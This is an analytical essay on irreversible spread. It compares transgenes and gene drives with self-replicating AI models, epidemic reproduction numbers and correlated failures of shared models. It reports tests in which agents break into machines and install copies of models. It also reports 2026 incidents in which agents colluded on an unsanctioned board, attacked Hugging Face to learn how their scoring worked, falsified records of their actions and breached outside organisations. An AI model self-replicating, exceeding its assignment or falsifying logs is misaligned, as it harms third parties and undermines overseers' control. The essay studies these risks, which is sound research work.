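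The falling pollen figures were misleading. In 2006, 62% of the established creeping bentgrass plants that the researchers tested in the area were transgenic. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith conclude that seed must have caused much of the spread, since over 90% of the seedlings from escaped resistant plants were also resistant. They still found resistant plants every year from 2008 to 2016, when the fields had been gone for thirteen years. They also identified 82 transgenic seedlings from redtop, a related grass, and one hybrid with a grass of a different genus.

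The resistance gene does not seem to put bentgrass at a disadvantage, and it helps wherever people spray glyphosate, as they did along the canals. *Annual Glyphosate Treatments Alter Growth of Unaffected Bentgrass (Agrostis) Weeds* reports an experiment that used ordinary bentgrass as a stand-in for resistant plants. The bentgrass grew larger and flowered more in sprayed plots, probably because the spray had killed its competitors. It is less certain that the gene is neutral in other plants where no glyphosate is sprayed. *Overexpressing Exogenous 5-Enolpyruvylshikimate-3-Phosphate Synthase (EPSPS) Genes Increases Fecundity and Auxin Content* reports higher seed output in the laboratory plant *Arabidopsis*, following a similar but disputed finding in rice.

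Resupply matters more for canola, an oilseed crop. Schafer, Ross and colleagues (2011), in *The Establishment of Genetically Engineered Canola Populations in the U.S.*, surveyed roadsides in North Dakota, which grows most American canola. According to Sohn, Pandian and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Unintentional Release of Feral Genetically Modified Rapeseed*, canola grew at 45% of the sites, and 80% of the plants tested carried a transgene. Travers, Bishop and Sagers (2024), in *Persistence of genetically engineered canola populations in the U.S.*, repeated the survey in 2021 and found canola at 42% of 623 sites, where 76% of the plants tested carried a transgene.

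In 2010, resistance to glyphosate and to glufosinate, another weedkiller, were about equally common. By 2021, glufosinate resistance was far more common on the roadsides, and apparently in the fields too, as one would expect if most roadside plants grew from recently spilled seed. But a quarter of the plants had no transgene, even though North Dakota's farmers grow almost only engineered canola. Travers and colleagues suggest that these plants may descend from older feral lines, or that natural selection favours plants that have lost the gene. If selection does favour such plants, the gene would stay common only as long as trucks keep spilling seed.

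In Mexico, where maize originated, small farmers save and exchange seed of local varieties, and these exchanges can carry transgenes over long distances. A 2001 report of transgenes in Oaxaca's maize led to years of dispute, and later studies disagreed. *Transgene flow in Mexican maize revisited* (Agapito-Tenfen, Lopez and colleagues, 2017) attributes the disagreement in part to the lack of a common detection method.

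Ayala-Angulo, González and colleagues (2023), in *Local and Regional Dynamics of Native Maize Seed Lot Use*, surveyed 906 small producers in 2017 and 2018 and compared their practices with genetic tests of their maize. The tests found transgenic sequences in 2% of seed lots from Mexico City, 7% from Oaxaca and 13% from Chiapas. Few samples matched a specific commercial variety, so the origin of most of this DNA is unclear. Imported grain is one likely source. Mexico buys at least 10 million tonnes of yellow maize a year, mostly from the United States, where about 95% of maize is engineered. It does not separate these imports from domestic grain. Kernels sold as food can germinate, and an earlier national survey found that almost 3% of farmers had planted grain from a state distributor.

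Transgenes have also entered Mexico's wild cotton, probably through seed that fell from vehicles carrying animal feed. *Residual Effects of Transgenic Cotton on the Intestinal Microbiota of Dysdercus concinnus* reports that an insect-resistance gene has been present in two Pacific regions since at least 2003. A 2008 survey recorded no transgenes on the Yucatán peninsula. Ten years later, Vázquez-Barrios, Boege and colleagues found them in 37 of 61 plants there (*Ongoing ecological and evolutionary consequences by the presence of transgenes*, 2021). All 61 grew in one two-hectare patch, so the proportion may be quite different elsewhere on the peninsula.

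### StarLink and the limits of a recall

The StarLink recall tested whether a company could withdraw an engineered crop after it had entered the food supply. StarLink was an insect-resistant maize that American regulators had approved in 1998 for animal feed and industrial use only, because they could not rule out that its protein, Cry9C, caused allergies. In September 2000, a coalition of campaign groups announced that tests had found StarLink DNA in taco shells. Farmers had planted StarLink on less than 1% of American maize land, but grain handlers had mixed it with other maize and its pollen had reached neighbouring fields.

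Food companies recalled about 300 products. Aventis, which owned StarLink, gave up StarLink's registration, and Aventis and the government bought back grain and contaminated seed. Federal health officials tested blood from people who had reported allergic reactions and found no sign of sensitivity to the StarLink protein, Cry9C. In 2008, the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that Cry9C was virtually gone from the food supply and advised ending routine testing.

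The release was largely reversible, though reversing it took years. Maize depends on people to plant it, and most American farmers buy new seed each season, so the authorities could cut off the supply. The same gene would have been harder to remove from Mexican villages where farmers replant their own seed. The recall also could not have undone any harm to people who had already eaten the maize.

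### When the gene spreads but the harm does not

Taleb and colleagues compare engineered genes with diseases that jump from animals to humans, since both enter a setting in which they did not evolve. This is a reasonable argument for expecting surprises. But people fall ill as a microbe multiplies inside them, whereas an engineered gene multiplies whenever its host plant reproduces, whether or not it does any damage. Evidence that a gene has spread is therefore not yet evidence of harm, and the same is true of the spread of AI models that anyone can copy.

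Risk assessors express the difference as

risk = exposure × hazard

and Ellstrand places gene flow under exposure. The hazard depends on what the gene does in the place where it arrives. In Oregon, resistant bentgrass became a weed of irrigation canals, a particular nuisance because glyphosate was the only permitted weedkiller there until regulators approved an alternative in 2017. In parts of Canada, canola plants with different resistance genes cross-pollinated, and their offspring survived several herbicides. Farmers could still kill these weeds by other means, though often less conveniently. Where nobody uses the herbicide in question, a resistant weed is hardly more troublesome than an ordinary one, so the gene can travel a long way without taking the damage with it.

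Vázquez-Barrios and colleagues looked for subtler effects in Mexican wild cotton. Cotton leaves secrete nectar that attracts ants, and some of these ants drive off leaf-eating insects. The researchers compared seven plants with a glyphosate-resistance gene, seven with an insect-resistance gene and seven with neither. The glyphosate-resistant plants made little nectar and suffered the most leaf damage, about 4% on average. Wild cotton tolerates far more damage than that, and the researchers did not measure whether the plants produced fewer seeds. Plants descended from crosses with farmed cotton also inherit many other crop genes, any of which might explain the difference. The result justifies a larger study but does not establish that the transgene harmed the population.

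Harm can also spread while the transgene stays where farmers planted it. Glyphosate-resistant crops encouraged farmers to spray the same chemical over enormous areas, which favoured any weed that survived it. Travers and colleagues count 17 glyphosate-resistant weed species in the United States. Most of these weeds evolved resistance instead of acquiring it from a crop, and their pollen and seed can carry it to other farms. Harm also spread through trade, where people's response reached farther than the physical damage, as it did after nuclear accidents. Travers and colleagues cite an estimate that American producers lost as much as $6.3 billion when foreign buyers and food companies rejected grain over unwanted transgenes.

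### Arguments over the verdict

In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine accepted that genes had spread from engineered crops but knew of no case in which one had harmed the environment by entering a wild relative. The committee found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, but warned that long-term ecological change is hard to assess. It also called herbicide resistance in weeds a major agricultural problem. The later canola and cotton studies add evidence of persistence, but neither documents serious ecological damage.

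Critics of the 2014 paper also object that "GMO" refers to a method of changing plants, not a common hazard. Field evidence largely supports them. According to Ellstrand, the problem weeds resulted from the inserted trait, herbicide tolerance, and not from genetic engineering itself. Conventional crops have caused similar problems. Crosses between ordinary beets and their wild relatives produced a costly weed in Europe, and domesticated coconut palms drove their wild ancestor to extinction by interbreeding with it. These cases contradict the claim by Taleb and his co-authors that mistakes in selective breeding die out locally.

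The category still has some use, because Ellstrand finds that free-living transgenic populations cause problems somewhat more often than feral conventional crops do. Dyer, Serratos-Hernández and colleagues (2009), in *Dispersal of Transgenes through Maize Seed Systems in Mexico*, give a possible reason for concern, which is that domestication often removes abilities that plants need to live without people, whereas many transgenes add abilities that could help a wild plant survive. This is a better biological argument for the 2014 paper's verdict than that paper's own example of a fish gene in a tomato.

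Another objection is that ecosystems damp small disturbances. Taleb and his co-authors accept this for natural variations but not for new crops that seed companies spread quickly. Damping eliminates genes that put their carriers at a disadvantage, but it provides little protection against a gene that helps its carriers, because selection makes that gene more common.

Their reply about potatoes is less convincing. They argue that if potatoes and tomatoes had damaged their new surroundings, the consequences would have stopped the plants from spreading. Invasive species, which their paper lists among systemic dangers, are a counterexample, because a plant can spread by crowding out its neighbours.

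The Russian roulette argument is stronger, and a calculation supports it. If n independent releases have all passed without disaster, one can be 95% confident only that the chance of disaster per release is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 14 releases, that upper limit is about 19%. Even a clean record of a thousand independent releases would only lower it to 0.3%, which does not exclude a rare catastrophe. Ellstrand's thousand populations are weaker evidence than that, because they descend from a few crops and carry a few types of gene, so they are far from independent.

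But biologists have more evidence than a count of harmless trials, because they know what the common transgenes do and can measure whether plants carrying them leave more offspring. Comparing the crops to Russian roulette assumes that the danger exists, which is the point in dispute. Taleb and his co-authors reply that asking biologists about the risk is like asking a carpenter about the odds at roulette. But the odds for a transgene depend on seed size, local viruses and spraying, as the papaya and squash cases show.

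The premise that engineered crops spread irreversibly therefore holds for some crops but not all, and even a small planting can be enough, as in Oregon. The record contains no evidence that this spread leads to systemic ruin. However, the critics' evidence covers only the traits that companies have sold so far, so it cannot show that a future trait would be safe if it gave wild plants a large advantage in many environments.

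### Gene drives

A gene drive is a clearer case of an engineered genetic change that spreads itself. Normally a parent with one copy of a gene passes it to about half of its offspring. In a common design, the drive carries instructions for CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. CRISPR cuts the partner chromosome, and the cell repairs the break by copying in the drive. Nearly all the offspring then inherit the drive.

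If q is the drive's frequency in a population and c is the fraction of cases in which copying succeeds, the frequency in the next generation is

q + c × q × (1 − q)

provided that the drive does not affect survival or fertility. Starting from 1%, with c at 95%, the difference from ordinary genes is large:

| Generation | Neutral gene | Gene giving 10% more offspring per copy | Gene drive |
|---|---|---|---|
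| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 1% | 1.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 1% | 2.6% | 99.8% |

A drive can spread even if it harms its carriers. If carriers leave a fraction s fewer offspring, a rare drive still increases as long as (1 + c)(1 − s) is greater than 1. With c at 95%, it can spread even when carriers lose almost half their offspring. An ordinary transgene that did this much harm would soon disappear.

The harm and the gene can therefore spread together, sometimes by design. In 2018, Kyrou and colleagues described a drive that disrupts a gene female malaria mosquitoes need to develop normally. It spread through two caged populations and wiped them out within 7 to 11 generations. In the wild, the same result could save many people from malaria, so a drive's ability to spread does not settle whether using it would be wrong. But a developer who discovered a mistake after release could not recall the insects.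 A second drive might overwrite the first, though it would leave engineered DNA behind.

The National Academies were more cautious about drives than about crops. *Gene Drives on the Horizon*, which they also published in 2016, found too little evidence to support releasing drives into the environment, though it endorsed laboratory research and tightly controlled field trials. But drives work only in species that reproduce sexually, they spread slowly in species with long generations, and mutations at the target site can make a population resistant. A drive also stays within species that interbreed, so it would cause a wider disaster only if other species, or people, depended heavily on the one it altered or removed.

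## Networked deployment and self-copying software

A gene drive spreads among insects only when they mate, whereas software needs just a connection and a machine able to run it. AI agents already work on connected machines with permission to act on others. In its ability to spread, advanced AI is more like a living plant than a nuclear reactor. In test networks, some AI models can now break into a weakly protected computer and start a working copy of themselves there, but there is no documented case of a model spreading from machine to machine this way outside a test. Whether one could keep spreading depends on its reproduction number, a measure epidemiologists use for diseases.

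### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes. With a computer worm, a program that spreads between machines on its own, each infected machine is a case, and

R = n × p

Here n is the average number of suitable machines that an infected machine attacks before somebody cleans it or switches it off, and p is the chance that an attack leaves a working copy.

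If R is below 1, each generation of cases is on average smaller than the one before. One case leads to R cases, then to R², and so on, so the average total, counting the first case, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

That gives 2 cases at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. Individual outbreaks vary widely around these averages. If the number of new cases per case follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, about one outbreak in 60 at R = 0.9 reaches a hundred cases.

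Above 1, the average generation grows, but a particular outbreak may still die out while it is small. That happens only if every new case caused by the first one starts a line that also dies out. With Poisson numbers, the probability q of dying out therefore satisfies

q = e^(−R(1 − q))

| R | Average total cases | Chance that the outbreak dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100% |
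| 1.1 | no finite average | 82% |
| 1.5 | no finite average | 42% |
| 2 | no finite average | 20% |
| 3 | no finite average | 6% |

At R = 1.5, each release has a 42% chance of dying out, which is little protection against repeated releases. The chance that five independent releases all die out is only about 1%.

The table assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines, but in a real outbreak the supply is limited. When only a fraction s of the machines remains vulnerable, the reproduction number falls to R × s. An outbreak that began at 1.5 therefore stops growing once a third of the vulnerable machines have been infected or repaired, while one that began at 4 stops growing only after three-quarters have. Worms with the same R can also spread at different speeds, since one that copies itself in minutes spreads much faster than one that needs days.

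Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) suggest in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that pandemics and computer viruses may be the only two fields in which something highly infectious spreads along global connections before anyone has a remedy.

### How WannaCry stopped

WannaCry, which appeared on 12 May 2017, had an R far above 1 for a few hours. It encrypted the files on Windows computers and demanded a ransom, and it reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. On the first day, a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it. The worm was written to stop if the address responded, so that version largely stopped spreading.

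Hutchins's discovery was partly luck. The patch Microsoft had published two months earlier was a more dependable remedy. As more people installed it, fewer machines were vulnerable to later versions that lacked the check. A variant still halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in August 2018, which shows how long a worm can survive on unpatched machines.

AI could weaken this kind of defence. In The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot explains that older worms relied on a fixed set of flaws, so repairing those flaws protected a machine. A worm that uses an AI model can adapt its attack to each device and exploit configuration errors as well as software flaws. Papernot's team built a prototype from freely available models, and *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes it as learning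 while it spreads. Papernot stresses that a human still has to launch such a worm.

### Copies, actions and output

"Spread" can mean several things for an AI model. The model may copy itself to a second machine, which then runs the same weights. An agent may stay where it is and act on other systems remotely, as a human intruder does. Or people or other agents may pass on harmful output, such as a false story or a malicious instruction.

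A developer can stop an agent that acts remotely by switching it off, although any damage it has done remains. Shutting down the original does not stop a copy on somebody else's machine, and output that people have saved survives even if every copy of the model disappears.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication strictly, as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision, including the weights, the application code and the software needed to run them. An agent built on a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, normally has no access to those weights, so it could copy only the program around the model and keep using the developer's servers. These partial copies are small and easy to move, but the developer can cut them all off once it recognises them.

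Output is the easiest of the three to move, since a harmful message may be only a few kilobytes and needs no special hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 demonstration by Cohen and colleagues in which AI applications passed a text to one another, like a computer worm. Harmful output may spread more slowly among people. Darius and his co-authors count gradual erosion, such as growing polarisation on social media, as a systemic risk alongside sudden failures such as a blackout.

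Evidence on how far AI output misleads people is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran randomised trials comparing chatbots with ordinary internet searches on political questions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that both increased belief in accurate information to almost the same extent. But the trials measured effects on the person who used the chatbot, while R depends on how many others that person then tells.

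### The size of a copy

Copying a large model is limited by its size. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1 terabyte. Sending it over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second takes

8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds

or about 2.2 hours. WannaCry's program was smaller than 4 megabytes, so the model is at least 250,000 times as large.

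To run the model at a useful speed, the receiving machine also has to hold the weights in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that perform AI calculations. At 80 gigabytes per chip, a common size, the weights alone fill 13 chips, and the calculations need further memory. Chips with more memory reduce the number, but very few computers have close to this capacity. For a copied model, n therefore counts only suitable servers, which are far fewer than the devices on the internet.

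A model's size should also make copying easier to notice. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that a file of weights is simple to copy exactly, but that defenders would easily detect the covert spread of a current large model. Air and colleagues are less confident, since large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, and they cite a median of ten days before an organisation detects an intruder. Both can be right, because a terabyte arriving at a small office stands out, while the same transfer may go unnoticed at an AI data centre, which would also have enough accelerators to run the copy.

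A model could in principle avoid the transfer by training a new model on its own output. Hintze tried this with one of the smallest available models, with 0.6 billion parameters. After about two days on one powerful accelerator, the new model beat random guessing on a set of standard tests by only about a third as much as the original did. Hintze estimates that making a hundred better copies on a single consumer graphics card would take about four and a half years. This method is therefore impractical for large models at present.

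A model that only makes exact copies of its file cannot evolve as a weed does, because natural selection requires variation between generations. The model could still adapt its behaviour while running, and people can modify a released model, but neither depends on inherited copying errors.

Smaller models can run on less powerful hardware, but they are usually less capable. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this trade-off and published the results on 12 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, a model with 744 billion parameters completed a full installation sequence across eight simulated devices in four of five trials, and across seven in the fifth. But it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on the devices, which could not have run the large one. None of the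 other freely available models that Anthropic tested completed the sequence without its help.

The researchers also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or 1,000 tokens in 43 minutes. A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word. The arrangement also lowers R, because an infection has to capture 15 boxes to produce one working copy.

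These limits may not last. AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that the researchers think small models could behave like worms within months, though each copy might take days to make. They based a rough estimate of the possible spread on Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that infected more than two million machines at its peak. An outside computer scientist told AFP that the findings matched similar recent work but nobody had verified them independently.

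### Tests of component skills

Most official testing has examined the separate skills that self-replication requires. AISI's main tool, *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), divides the process into obtaining resources, taking a copy of the weights, installing it on new computers, and remaining there for a long time. It contains 86 tasks in 20 families. The five leading models in the original study posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded at many of the components.

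AISI found that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. The tasks include simplified versions of buying computing power and passing the identity checks that financial services require. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at the later steps of installing a copy and keeping it running.

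AISI judged in the same report that models were unlikely to replicate successfully "in real-world conditions". The tasks are simpler than their real counterparts, and a real attempt would have to complete several of them in sequence undetected. A 60% average success rate on the tasks does not give the probability of escape. An attempt with four independent stages, each with a 60% chance of success, would complete all four only 13% of the time, but real stages are not independent and an agent can try again after a failure.

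AISI also found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. A model that can copy itself won't necessarily try to, though whether it tries may depend on circumstances. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a suitable computer cluster and came under operational pressure. A person who wants to create a worm can also instruct a model to copy itself.

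How long a copy survives deserves more attention than it gets, because a copy that lasts ten times as long can attack about ten times as many machines, if it can find them. *SOCK* (2025), which proposes another set of tests, criticises earlier experiments for often omitting persistence and underplaying limits on computing power and money.

### Complete copies in a test network

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research went further and tested the whole process. Each agent had to break into a computer that the researchers had made vulnerable, install a model there and get it to answer requests. The experiments used versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models. Claude and GPT agents cannot access their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

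| Agent | Released | Installed | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | – | itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | itself | 33% |

The percentages exclude runs in which the agent refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time, and counting those runs lowers its rate from 19% to about 7%. Refusals are a weak barrier for open-weight models, however, because anyone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse.

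Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two large accelerators, while Qwen3.6-27B needs one. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. The researchers then tested whether copies could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The targets differed at each step. In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the trial.

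This is the best evidence so far that AI models can reproduce over several generations, but it does not measure R. Each copy had exactly one machine to attack (n = 1), so R equals the success rate and cannot exceed 1, however capable the model is.

The experiment does provide an estimate of p, which can be used to calculate how large n must be for R to exceed 1. At a 33% success rate, each copy would have to attack more than three suitable machines during its life. At 19% the figure is just over five, and at 6% it is about 16. If defenders took ten days to respond, a copy would have time for many more attacks than that, so time is unlikely to be what limits R.

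The supply of targets is the tighter limit. A suitable machine needs accelerators, a connection the agent can reach and a weakness it can exploit. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck, but they told their agents where to look. Each target also had one simple flaw and none of the defences that real companies use, so p would probably be lower elsewhere. On the other hand, they did not train any model for the task, and both Claude and GPT improved greatly within a year.

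Anthropic and OpenAI have both reduced the formal role of self-replication in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved it from the capabilities that can delay a release to a research category.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents reached real outside systems without having to copy themselves. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills, and some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files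 on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

The harm crossed an organisational boundary, so it was not strictly local. The agents affected at least one outside party besides Hugging Face, since they also ran code in a computing environment that another company's customer had rented. METR did not examine whether the agents used the board to attack anyone else.

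The attack also stopped. Activity fell on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. But METR does not know why so many runs ended at once, so it is hard to credit the decline to anyone's defences. OpenAI says its own systems remained compromised after 13 July.

OpenAI had launched the agents in the METR report, and the report describes no new copies of the model on Hugging Face's machines. However, behavior spread among the agents. More than 50 joined the board within hours of its first message, and over 90% of the 533 agents active there when the attack began soon took part in it. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to one coordinating agent. A technique for falsifying the record of an agent's actions spread less widely, to about 7% of the agents in METR's data.

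Such figures do not establish an outbreak with R above 1, although they resemble one. Agents could find the board independently, as people might all fall ill from one contaminated well without infecting one another, and OpenAI added new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. One company was running all the agents at risk, so the behaviour could not outlast their runs unless some other agent read the messages.

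Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), its models broke into three real organisations during wrongly configured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. These cases also crossed organisational boundaries, and the reported damage was small. But the 15 systems are a first generation of cases, and R depends on how many other systems each of them infected.

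Simulated tests give a better idea of how often such behaviour occurs. In September, The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that an early version of OpenAI's latest model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of AISI's runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. These unrequested attacks reach victims through software they rely on. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's filters against hacking, so the rates do not apply to the public product. Because all the targets were simulated, the runs measure the tendency to cross a boundary but do not show what would stop the harm afterwards.

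### What would show R above 1

The clearest evidence that R is above 1 would be a chain of infections outside any test, in which copies made by other copies produced more than one new copy each on average. Investigators would have to include copies that failed to reproduce in that average. A single large cluster would not be enough, since an R of 0.9 occasionally produces a hundred cases. A single failed outbreak would also not prove that R is below 1.

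A collection of small outbreaks is more informative. Because the average total is 1 / (1 − R) when R is below 1, investigators can estimate R as

1 − (number of outbreaks / total number of cases)

If 20 separate releases led to 50 infected machines in all, R would be about 0.6. If the estimate rose towards 1 over several years, that would be a warning before any outbreak grew large.

If cases kept increasing after the original operator had shut everything down, that would also show that the copies were sustaining themselves. In July, the number of active agents rose when OpenAI launched more and fell when their runs ended, as one would expect if the source was sustaining the activity.

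Researchers could estimate R without waiting for an outbreak. They could survey how many reachable servers have suitable accelerators and known weaknesses, and combine that count with success rates from a test on a closed network. In the test, copies would choose among many realistic machines while defenders respond. This would measure n and p together, including how long copies survive.

An R above 1 would show that the harm can propagate, which is only one part of the 2014 test. WannaCry had an R above 1 but brought no one close to ruin. The damage a self-copying AI model could do would depend on what each copy did with its access and whether people could remove copies faster than new ones appeared.

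Data on real incidents is scarce because the public learns mainly what developers choose to release. The Standard quotes Papernot complaining that academics need far more information to develop countermeasures in time. He recommends mandatory reporting of security incidents. This would also give researchers the counts of small and failed outbreaks they need to estimate R.

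## Shared models and correlated failure

A fault in a model that millions of people already use can harm all of them on the same day, even if nothing connects them except the model. Unlike a worm, whose reproduction number measures how well it spreads from one machine to the next, the fault doesn't have to spread. This is correlated failure, the danger that Taleb and his co-authors saw in monoculture. AI is vulnerable to it because a few companies serve most users and rival models make many of the same mistakes. Recent failures of shared software reached millions of people within minutes or hours, but engineers repaired most of the damage within hours or days. These failures support the claim that harm can be system-wide without spreading, but none on record came near to ruin.

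### Why a shared fault does not average out

Suppose that n users each face a loss with variance σ², a measure of how widely the loss varies around its average. Let ρ be the correlation between any two users' losses, which is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the total loss is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss:

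σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

With ρ at 0, only the 1/n term remains, so the average becomes steadier as more users join. This is why an insurer can predict next year's house fires fairly well. With ρ above 0, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many users there are. The 1/n term is about equal to this minimum when n reaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of only 0.01, the variance is about 2% of σ² with a hundred users and 1.1% with a thousand, and it approaches 1% as more join.

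If a million users each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure on any day, and the failures are independent, about 1,000 users experience one each day, give or take 32 (one standard deviation). If all the failures come from one shared fault, the daily average is still 1,000, but all million users experience a failure on the same day, on average once every 1,000 days, and none do on the other days.

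Even a very low correlation can hide such a day. The middle two rows of this table have the same average and the same correlation, but their worst days differ about ninetyfold:

| How the failures arise | Average per day | ρ | A bad day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1,000 | 0 | about 1,100 failures |
| 1.1% of users fail together on one day in 11 | 1,000 | 0.01 | about 11,000 failures |
| Mostly independently, plus a fault that hits everyone on one day in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 failures |
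| Entirely from a shared fault, on one day in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 failures |

A fault that occurs on one day in 100,000 happens about once every 274 years, so records of ordinary days would provide almost no evidence about it. A measured correlation shows that users are not independent, but not how bad the worst day could be.

### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to computers running its Falcon software. Falcon works at the deepest level of the Windows operating system, so when it failed to read the file, the whole computer crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. They were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest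 American companies at $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could not receive the correction because they crashed each time they restarted. Technicians had to repair them one at a time. CrowdStrike reported that 97% of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July, six days after the failure.

The same mechanism would apply to an AI model of the kind discussed here, although Falcon is not one. The failure reached computers around the world within an hour and a half, even though no computer infected another (R was zero).

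An outage at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 made ChatGPT and Claude, which belong to competing companies, unavailable to many users. Cloudflare carries and protects the traffic of roughly a fifth of all websites. One of its tools uses a machine-learning model to judge whether a visitor is a person or a program, and Cloudflare sends that model a new settings file every few minutes. A database change doubled the size of the file, which then exceeded a limit in the software that reads it, and that software crashed across Cloudflare's network. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and Cloudflare had restored everything in under six.

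Cloudflare's engineers recovered faster because they could still reach their own broken machines and send them an older file. The speed of repair depends both on how soon somebody finds the fault and on whether the failed system can still receive the fix.

### Whether rival models make the same mistakes

People who use the same model are exposed to the same faults. Using several models would help if they failed on different questions. The worry that they might fail on the same ones is called "algorithmic monoculture", which *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces to a 2021 analysis by Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed that a scoring rule can be the best choice for each decision maker individually but leave society worse off when everyone adopts it.

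*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. Because two good models will often agree simply by both being right, the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer. On the first leaderboard they did so 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, where there were three wrong answers to choose from, the figures were 60% and 33%.

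Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. It compares observed agreement with the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

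(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In the simplest version, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, they exceed the expected agreement by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, and the score is 0.5. The researchers' version also uses the probability each model gives to every possible answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend.

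Newer studies mostly agree, though the size of the effect varies a great deal:

- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as for two Gemini models from Google. Between a leading model and an open-weight one it was only 0.07.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.
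- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used questions that call for a rough numerical estimate and found a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors. By the variance formula, 30 such models are worth only 1.65 independent ones.
- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) is a partial exception. Across 62 tasks, the deviations of Claude and Gemini were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, whereas those of a cluster of other models averaged 0.90.

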